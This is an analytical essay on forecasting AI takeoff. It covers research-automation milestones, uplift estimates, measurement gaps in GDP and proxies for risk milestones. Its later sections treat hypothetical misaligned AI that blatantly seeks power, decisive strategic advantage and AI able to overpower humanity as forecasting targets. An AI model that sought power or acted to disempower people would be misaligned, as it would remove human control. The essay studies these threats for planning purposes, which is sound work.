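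Growth of 2,000% is a 21-fold increase, far above the threefold dividing line in Christiano's model. But he measures AI output by the human work it replaces, and an AI that produces 21 times as much text, or text of much higher quality, doesn't necessarily replace 21 times as many workers. Forecasters using the same model could therefore predict a slow or a fast takeoff depending on the growth rate they choose for AI output.

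Statistics can also miss production that has an ordinary market price. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs estimated that revenue from AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true" US GDP since 2022, most of which didn't appear in official figures. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) reports that American companies now invest about $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly triple the 2023 level, but that official GDP figures miss most of the value Nvidia adds by designing the chips.

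The gap arises because foreign contractors make the chips, and Nvidia sells them to foreign server makers before they reach the United States. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the chip, now inside a server, for $50,000.

| Entry in US GDP | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
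| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

Customs officials don't record an export because the chip wasn't in the United States when Nvidia sold it. There is no export of intellectual property either, because the contractors don't pay Nvidia for its designs. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the GDP figures, told Epoch AI that information on such sales isn't available from customs documents or other sources. Taiwan's statistics correctly leave out Nvidia's contribution, so that contribution is missing from gross world product as well.

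Epoch AI estimates that this made US growth over the past year look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it was. Official growth in the latest quarter was only 1.5%. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their current pace, the error could reach almost two percentage points by the end of 2028. Both estimates use Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether this makes them too high or too low.

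Another official measure, gross domestic income, adds up wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's contribution. But it also has errors, partly because people underreport their income. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP. New international guidelines would count Nvidia's foreign sales as American exports, but the bureau took five years to adopt the previous update.

The United States accounts for about a quarter of world GDP, so understating US growth by 0.3 percentage points lowers measured world growth by less than 0.1 points. Understating it by two points would lower world growth by about half a point. An error of that size is too small to change the result of Christiano's test, which requires growth of about 19% a year for four years. But it could delay when measured growth passes 5%, making the climb from 5% to 20% look shorter than it was.

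## Measuring milestones in the automation of AI research

AI may speed up AI research years before it speeds up the world economy, because the companies that build AI can use it immediately and do most of their work on computers. Forecasters therefore need a way to measure how much AI helps researchers well before it can replace them.

### Cognitive output

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures cognitive output, the progress made per month in software research and other mental work such as mathematics, strategy and persuasion. He expresses it in remote-worker equivalents, so if people and AI together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would without AI, their cognitive output is 1,000. "Without AI" means without any AI developed after 2020, since researchers already had some AI tools by then.

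One of Davidson's takeoff periods starts when AI raises research output to twice what people would produce alone, and ends when output reaches ten times what they would. Over that period, a laboratory with 500 researchers would go from doing the work of 1,000 to doing the work of 5,000. This measure can be used without deciding which system counts as AGI. But it doesn't distinguish between the kinds of AI that could produce the gain, and Davidson thinks a tenfold gain may be much less risky if the AI makes no plans of its own.

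Having ten times as many workers speeds up research less than tenfold, because research is hard to split among many people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the gain in coding speed is roughly the square root of the gain in the number of coders. If the same held for all research, Davidson's period would run from a 1.4-fold to a 3.2-fold gain in speed. Published figures for research uplift can refer to either workers or speed, so comparing them requires checking which one each figure uses.

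Davidson measures people and AI together because he sees no clean way to divide credit for their output. In his example, output equals the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs. Ten people and 50 AIs produce 500 units, but either group would produce nothing alone, so either could be credited with all 500.

The problem remains even when people can work without AI. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 units a month without AI and 500 with it, while the AI produces nothing without them. Removing the AI would cut output by 400 units, and removing the people would cut it by 500. These losses add up to 900 units, although the laboratory produced only 500. One could therefore credit AI with 80% of the research or people with all of it, but the multiplier is five in either case.

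Calculating the multiplier requires knowing what the same people would have done without AI, and this is getting harder to find out. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, reports that METR could not run a randomised trial of AI's effect because developers now like working with it so much.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what AI could replace. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, uses a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

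For a company with 200 research engineers, this means 6,000 agents that together do as much coding as 180,000 copies of the best engineer. The 5% limit matters because the company also needs its chips for other work. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company in 2027 would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% to run their experiments and 20% to generate training data.

Requiring so many fast copies delays the milestone. Lifland's median estimate, at the 2024 rate of progress, was 6.9 months to get from AI that could do the work at human cost and speed to a superhuman coder. His 80% interval ran from one month to four years.

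The automated coder, which the AI Futures Project adopted in December 2025, is a much lower bar. It only has to be as productive by itself as the company's human coders would be without AI, again on 5% of the company's compute. An automated coder could therefore be slower than a person if the company ran enough copies. The later milestones add research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results) and then other work.

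| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Supply 30 agents per research engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer | 5% of the company's |
| Automated coder | Match the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate coding, and show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one | 5% for coding, 1% for research taste |
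| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | The same |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of US remote jobs and match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of US AI compute for any 10% of the jobs |

The AI Futures Project judges the later milestones as if the AI had arrived today, so they don't become harder to reach as companies hire more people. It measures gaps between researchers in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above it. The project defines the last milestone, artificial superintelligence, by a similar rule for remote jobs in general.

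TED-AI resembles AGI as Davidson defines it, but it must match top experts instead of ordinary professionals, with three months of preparation instead of a year. The compute limit puts it between performing tasks and automating them. If the United States had 50 million remote jobs, TED-AI running on half of the country's AI chips would have to be able to replace any 5 million of those workers, but not all 50 million at once. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to such general abilities very rough.

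Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, considers AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Suppose AI alone makes 100 units of progress, people alone make 100, and the two together make 300. AI matches people working without it, which is the kind of test an automated coder has to pass. But firing the staff would slow progress by two-thirds, so AI research would be far from fully automated by this definition. The blog warns that changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast of a few years.

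Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses two milestones as the ends of a capability index, with the automated coder at 0 and TED-AI at 1. Gan assumes that getting from one to the other takes 18 months at full speed. Because better AI speeds up research in the model, the index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1. The 18-month figure is a judgement from an AI Futures Project scenario, so Gan's work is not independent evidence for it.

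### Three ways to date the automated coder

Until 2026, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In August 2026, it added revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

The time-horizon method requires guessing what horizon a milestone needs, and the guesses vary widely. For the superhuman coder, Lifland and colleagues gave medians of 1.5 months and ten years of working time. If the horizon were 16 hours today and doubled every four months, it would reach 1.5 months in about 16 months and ten years in about 41 months. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and its forecasters disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

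It prefers coding uplift because its forecasters have a clearer idea of the uplift an automated coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the automated coder around May 2028. The table varies one of his estimates at a time.

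| Current uplift | Doubling time | Final uplift | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The final uplift matters much less than the current one, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff's estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

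These surveys are a weak basis for a trend. The 1.25 figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo points out that if staff overestimate the gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still right. But the overestimate could have grown as the tools became more impressive.

One reader of the August post objected that a speed-up of human coders, however large, doesn't show that AI could code without them. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the relationship between the two depends on how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. If AI still can't do a few tasks long after it can do most of them, uplift can be high well before the automated coder arrives.

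The revenue method relates a leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain. Suppose the automated coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year, and the leading company now earns $70 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 14-fold, which would take 17 more points, or about 14 months at 15 points a year. The $1 trillion is only an illustration, and forecasters have to guess the real figure too. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company reserves for customers, neither of which measures coding ability.

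All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift estimates, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views.

Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August forecasts were slightly earlier still. These forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so the real date would be later if a government or company slowed development.

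### Code, research work, output and overall speed

News about the automation of AI research often treats four different quantities as one. Anthropic has published a figure related to each of them.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
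| Code merged per contributor per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 |
| AI's effect on the overall pace of progress | "Well short of" a sustained doubling | April 2026 |

The figure for Claude's share of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was below 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A high share doesn't by itself mean engineers get more done, because Claude might only be writing code they would have written anyway. The eightfold rise in code suggests it does more than that. But if Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, people would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before. Handwritten code would have stayed level only if Claude's share were 87.5%.

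Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the work of building its next AI models, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). This share covers more than coding. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals.

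People still supervise the work that Claude "leads." Even if they spent no time on that 26% and moved to the remaining tasks, the lower-bound formula for automation would imply that research proceeds only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, well short of doubling.

Kwa tried to work out output per researcher from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives

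researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This assumes that code and other research work are moderately substitutable, but the result hardly changes if they aren't. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies at different elasticities of substitution. A low elasticity means extra code is of little use without more of the other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
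|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees many hours for other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel when code output rises eightfold.

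Not all code is equally valuable, however. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose, a figure he roughly estimated from an early-2025 trial. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than coding. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with him, and no one else has checked his mathematics.

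An uplift of 2.5 can be consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI hasn't doubled its overall pace, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed of progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.5 makes progress 1.66 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast. But compute isn't fixed. If it grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, with AI contributing only a factor of two. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal without crossing a threshold based on AI's contribution.

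In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Such a system might raise each researcher's output, but OpenAI's claim is about the kind of task AI can do and doesn't include a figure for the increase.

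OpenAI also published its spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Spending is an input, so it could grow that fast even if the extra work were of little value.

The companies reported all these figures about themselves, and Kwa's estimate starts from Anthropic's count. Anthropic hasn't published its method for judging the overall pace. People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

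METR has tried an outside measure based on a public contest to train a small language model fastest. Contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. An AI agent would be cheaper than a person if it found such gains for less than that. At the time of METR's estimate, agents had made only small contributions to the record.

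Counting such gains can still exaggerate what agents add. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low apples. If an agent makes 30 easy improvements that would have taken a researcher a day each, it saves 30 days. But the agent still can't make the difficult improvements, and it leaves fewer easy ones for people to find.

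### When faster research sustains itself

Suppose AI permanently doubled research output and then stopped improving. Progress would be faster at first, but researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and the growth rate would drift back towards its old level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, staff would double in about ten months anyway, so the lasting benefit of the AI would be a lead of about ten months.

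The model behind AI 2027 left out this effect, so a permanent doubling of research output doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for ever. When the AI Futures Project corrected this and lowered its estimate of how much early AI would help, its median date for the superhuman coder became about two years later.

For an acceleration to sustain itself, AI's help must keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the research. In Cunningham's terms, a 1% increase in research has to lead, through better AI, to a further increase of more than 1%. METR (2026), which employs two of that paper's nine authors, assesses the risks of future AI and so wants to know whether to expect such an acceleration.

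The loop can also run through the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson and other economists, treats AI as one sector among several whose research helps the others, as Tadepalli summarises it. Loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can then do so together. Suppose a doubling of all past research makes software 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.35 times as good. Neither gain alone doubles the supply of AI researchers, but together they raise it about 2.2-fold, which is more than enough for the next doubling of research. Better chips take longer than better software because someone has to manufacture them.

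Tadepalli asks whether software progress alone could sustain the loop if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. He distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall output, as they do in models of the whole economy. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same supply of AI labour over more tasks, which helps only at first, because the supply never grows.

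He measures each kind of progress by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above one is enough to keep the loop going.

efficiency return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The growth rates are instantaneous, so 0.92 means that the compute AI needs for the same work falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The 0.92 figure combines three estimates of training efficiency with the decline in compute needed to reach a fixed score on science questions.

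To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. He uses the human completion times of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work there is of each length, and concludes that every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software. This gives a capability return of 3.45, meaning that the most research the laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour doubles 3.45 times.

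Both returns are above one, but the return for efficiency is only slightly above. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49%, capability alone was sufficient in 37%, and efficiency alone was sufficient in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which he considers the firmer result.

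The capability estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling a laboratory's real work, which may include many more projects that last for months. At the low end of his range for this input, with the others unchanged, the return falls to about 1.4, which is still enough. A bigger problem is that his model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, which could run short however many researchers there are.

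### More copies or more capable ones

Better software can let a company run more copies of the same AI, or it can produce an AI that does things the old one couldn't. Many growth models treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that if they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

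His formula shows roughly how much the difference matters. In the table, the human researchers alone produce 1 unit of research, and the columns show the ratio of the laboratory's AI labour to its human labour.

| Share of research tasks AI can perform | 10 times as much AI labour | 100 times as much AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 |

Ten times as many copies of an AI raise output by less than a third if the AI can perform half the tasks, but about sixfold if it can perform 90% of them. The number of agents is therefore of little use for estimating research uplift without the share of tasks they can perform.

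Tadepalli's two categories don't exactly match "more copies" and "more capable". If an AI gets better at a task it could already do, he counts the gain as efficiency, because he assumes one excellent attempt is worth some number of adequate ones. This assumption is more plausible for debugging a program than for choosing which experiment to run.

The AI Futures Project's model centres on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Once AI automates coding, a laboratory can set up far more experiments than it has the compute to run. Adding more copies of the AI then helps less and less, while better taste lets the laboratory learn more from each experiment. In the model's median case, improvements in taste alone don't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research uplift takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than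 the last. Progress can still be rapid in the other simulations because rising compute and better coding also contribute.

Early evidence suggests that AI systems' research taste is improving quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, on tasks where the evaluators could verify the answers. The ability to choose a research direction that proves worthwhile only after a year is harder to test. A laboratory with many more AI researchers than experiments to give them would depend on that ability most.

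## Translating milestones that no model variable represents

A model can compute research uplift and GDP growth, but it has no variable for many of the events that worry governments most. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several, including AI that convinces more than 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative, misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power, and AI that gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage. It advises forecasters to map such milestones onto quantities in the model but doesn't explain how to choose the quantity or test the choice.

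A forecaster could skip the mapping and guess the training compute directly. Suppose AI that blatantly seeks power takes 10³¹ effective FLOP to train, and AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, takes 10³³. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the catastrophic AI arrives four years after the power-seeking one. But nobody has measured how power-seeking depends on training compute, so both inputs are guesses. Using a proxy, a quantity that the model computes and that stands in for the milestone, connects the guess to something other people can check.

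### A procedure for choosing a proxy

These four steps build on Davidson's advice, though he doesn't set them out himself:

1. State the mechanism, meaning what would have to happen in the world to produce the milestone.
2. Choose the variable closest to that mechanism.
3. Set a threshold for the variable, as a range.
4. Name an observation that would show the proxy is wrong, preferably one that people could make before the milestone arrives.

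The table applies the steps to the three milestones. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Milestone | Mechanism | Closest variable | Threshold | Evidence against the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% of world leaders expect AI to be transformative | Leaders see impressive demonstrations or large economic effects | Share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform | 2% to 20% | Most leaders still treat AI as an ordinary technology when it can do well over 20% of tasks |
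| Misaligned AI blatantly seeks power | AI can make long plans, understands its situation and has goals its developers didn't intend | Effective training compute | Enough for 20% to 60% of tasks | Much weaker AI clearly seeks power |
| AI gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage | One developer's AI improves faster than rivals can copy it | Leader's effective compute ÷ nearest rival's | 10 to 1,000 | A rival far behind on compute can still deter the leader |

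A proxy for the leaders' milestone also has to specify which leaders count. The United Nations has 193 member states, so 58 heads of government would pass 30%, even if none of them governed a country that makes chips or trains AI. If the milestone matters because leaders might regulate AI, the leaders of a few countries matter much more than the percentage.

The lower threshold of 20% for power-seeking comes from Davidson's strongest case for a fast takeoff. He argues that AI capable of giving people a clear warning about misalignment will probably arrive after AI can readily perform 20% of tasks, and that people will see an actual warning later still. He also thinks AI that could kill everyone will probably arrive before AI can perform 100% of tasks, so the time between a clear warning and that danger would be shorter than takeoff as he measures it.

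A decisive strategic advantage is harder to translate because it depends on one developer's lead over the others, while the quantities Davidson suggests describe the world as a whole. A forecaster can estimate the lead from how far behind the nearest rival is:

lead in software efficiency = 2^(years ahead ÷ doubling time)

In Davidson's simulations, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader's software about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival's five years before full automation, and 5.7 times as efficient one year before. A threshold stated in months would not distinguish these two leads. This calculation assumes that the rival can't steal the model or learn from the leader's published work, either of which would shrink the lead.

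### Four proxies for AI that could overpower humanity

Suppose the milestone is AI that could overpower humanity if it tried. At least four quantities could stand in for it, and each fits a different mechanism:

- **100% of cognitive tasks automated.** AI can do all the mental work that people can, so they have no remaining field in which to outwit it.
- **10 billion runnable AGIs.** AI has more total thinking capacity than humanity.
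- **Tenfold cognitive output.** AI speeds up work on strategy, persuasion and technology so much that people can't respond in time.
- **20% GDP growth.** AI runs so much of the economy that people depend on it and can't easily turn it off.

The median doubling times in Davidson's simulations are a starting point for finding when each proxy would reach its threshold. The third column shows the doubling times for world output as yearly growth.

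| Years before full automation | World output doubles in | Equivalent yearly growth | Software efficiency doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

World output that grows by 20% a year doubles in 3.8 years. This falls between the rows for five years and two years, and interpolating between them puts 20% growth about three years before full automation. Growth would reach 10% roughly four and a half years before full automation, and 30% a little over two years before.

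Cognitive output reaches ten times its level without AI later. Under the same formula that gives the bounds for GDP without a capital constraint, AI has to automate 90% of the relevant tasks if it has barely enough copies, or 54% if it has an unlimited number. On Davidson's curve, 54% is a little over two-fifths of the way from 20% to 100%, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. If takeoff lasts the median 2.9 years and progress doesn't slow down, this milestone comes at most 1.7 years before full automation. It could come sooner in AI research.

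The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that the world can typically run 10 billion AGIs less than two years after someone trains the first one, because automation improves chips and software extremely quickly around that time. In Davidson's best-guess case, the chips that trained the first AGI could run ten trillion copies, so there is no wait. If AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP to train, those chips could run ten million copies. Reaching 10 billion would then take two years at the recent 32-fold yearly growth in copies.

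The figure of 10 billion may also be too high, because AGIs don't sleep, retire or spend years at school. About 2.4 billion of them running around the clock would work as many hours as 10 billion full-time employees.

| Proxy | When it reaches its threshold in the model |
|---|---|
| 20% GDP growth | About three years before full automation |
| Tenfold cognitive output | Up to 1.7 years before full automation |
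| 100% of cognitive tasks automated | At full automation, by definition |
| 10 billion runnable AGIs | Usually within two years after the first AGI |

Since training the first AGI and full automation nearly coincide in most simulations, the four dates span up to five years, which is longer than the median takeoff. Two forecasters who agree on every input to the model could therefore disagree by up to five years about when AI could overpower humanity because they chose different proxies.

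The five-year figure is rough because it combines medians that Davidson took separately for each quantity at each date. The simulation with the median growth in output needn't be the one with the median growth in software. Suppose that in three simulations, 20% growth comes 1, 3 and 10 years before full automation, and 10 billion AGIs come 2, 0 and 1 years after it. The separate medians are 3 and 1, which add up to 4 years, but the total spans are 3, 3 and 11 years, with a median of 3. A proper estimate would measure the span within each simulation and then take the median.

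In the real world, delays in deploying AI could also change the order of the proxies. If firms took three years to put new AI to use, growth would reach 20% at about the time of full automation instead of three years before it. With a longer delay, the growth proxy would be among the last of the four to reach its threshold.

Some people think that only superintelligence could overpower humanity. If they are right, this milestone would come later, but Davidson thinks that superintelligence will probably follow AGI in under a year unless people deliberately slow down. He estimates that human researchers already double software efficiency about once a year. AGIs would increase the research effort more than tenfold, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. Expensive experiments and training runs that last for months could slow this down, but he still expects superintelligence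 within a year.

Of the four proxies, the share of tasks automated is probably the best for this milestone. Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently, and that AI able to kill everyone will probably come earlier. This makes 100% a reasonable upper threshold. A lower threshold of 50% would make the date at most 1.8 years earlier, on the same assumptions as for cognitive output.

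The fourth step of the procedure is hard for this milestone because a successful takeover would disprove the proxy too late to be useful. Realistic exercises could provide earlier evidence. If AI agents regularly defeated well-prepared human teams defending power grids or government networks while AI still failed at most paid work, even the 50% threshold would look too high.

### Checking the wake-up threshold

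Davidson assumes that the "wake-up", after which investment in AI accelerates, comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a proxy that people can now compare with events. By his conversion, AI could then add about $3 trillion a year to world GDP. In his model, real spending on research into chips grows at 17% a year after the wake-up instead of 4%, and spending on software research grows at 25% instead of 20%.

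Companies' spending suggests that they have already woken up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. By comparison, the entire semiconductor industry had revenues of about $550 billion a year when Davidson wrote.

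Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown by about 71% a year since then. The *Takeoff speeds report* expected the world's supply of AI chips to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up and called anything over 49% surprising (it gives these as instantaneous rates of 22% and 40%). The comparison is only approximate because the report's rates measure chip supply, while the companies' money also goes on land, buildings and higher prices.

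Measurements of AI's share of tasks range from 1% to the high teens, which is too uncertain to test the 6% threshold directly. The timing of the spending is more informative. Effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, which adds roughly ten percentage points a year in this range of Davidson's curve. If AI can perform 17% of tasks now, it could perform about 7% a year ago and less than 1% two years ago.

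The companies' spending was already rising quickly during that period. They spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times figures. That is about $450 billion a year, 80% above the 2024 level. Much of this increase came before AI reached 6%, even on a high estimate of today's task share, and all of it did on a low estimate. This inference relies on Davidson's curve and goes beyond anything he reports, but it suggests that 6% is too high a threshold for technology companies.

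One likely reason is that companies invest according to what they expect AI to do. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicted that the wake-up would probably come from impressive demonstrations, long before AI produced trillions of dollars a year. A forecaster could therefore drop the task share and define the wake-up by investment, which Epoch AI's GATE model includes in its feedback loop. For example, the threshold could be two consecutive years of AI investment growth above 50%.

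The wake-up is also less of a single event than it is in the model. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts governments and militaries among those who have to wake up, and the spending of four companies is little evidence that they have. Shareholders also have doubts. The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, as Finance.ua reports, and Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Bank of America nevertheless estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

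An early wake-up speeds up investment, which brings AGI closer. It also means that developers use up more of their room to expand training runs before AI can perform 20% of tasks, which makes a sudden hundredfold jump during takeoff less likely. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes this trade-off but doesn't conclude that developers should scale up early, since doing so could bring AGI forward by many years and leave less time to prepare.

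### The economy when AI reached the Critical cyber level

A second check uses a dangerous capability instead of a change in investment. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, one level above High. If economy-wide proxies were good early indicators of dangerous capabilities, at least some should have been close to their thresholds by then.

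| Indicator | Level around September 2026 | Threshold in the four-proxy example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive tasks | Between 1% and the high teens | 100% automated |
| Runnable AGIs | None | 10 billion |
| Research uplift at Anthropic | About 2.5 times, on one researcher's estimate | Tenfold cognitive output |
| Official US GDP growth | 1.5% | 20% |

None of the four was close, and AI revenue and firms' use of AI were still low. Capital spending did stand out, but it reflects what companies expect from AI more than what AI has done.

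The comparison is an inference from one case, and OpenAI made the classification itself. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers is also far from being able to overpower humanity, and some of the indicators measure AI's impact instead of its capabilities. But the case fits Kokotajlo's argument that AI could become dangerous before it changes the economy.

It also suggests why such proxies may give late warnings. They average over all kinds of work, while AI is unusually good at software, which cyberattacks require. A forecaster could allow for this by giving cyber work its own compute requirement, much as Davidson does for AI research. If AI needed only a hundredth of the effective compute for expert cyber work that it needed for typical office work of similar difficulty, and effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it would master the cyber work almost two years earlier.

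Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend matching the evidence to the decision. They think governments should base safety and security measures on what AI can do, but can wait for visible effects on the labour market before adjusting jobs policy. By that rule, a finance ministry could reasonably have used the economic indicators in September 2026, while an agency defending hospitals against hackers needed capability tests.

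### Whether the proxies are worth using

In defense of proxies, Davidson claims only that the milestones his framework can't predict are plausibly correlated with things it can predict. Even a rough correlation is useful for planning. If the plausible thresholds all fall within a few years of one another, a government can prepare for that whole period without knowing which is right.

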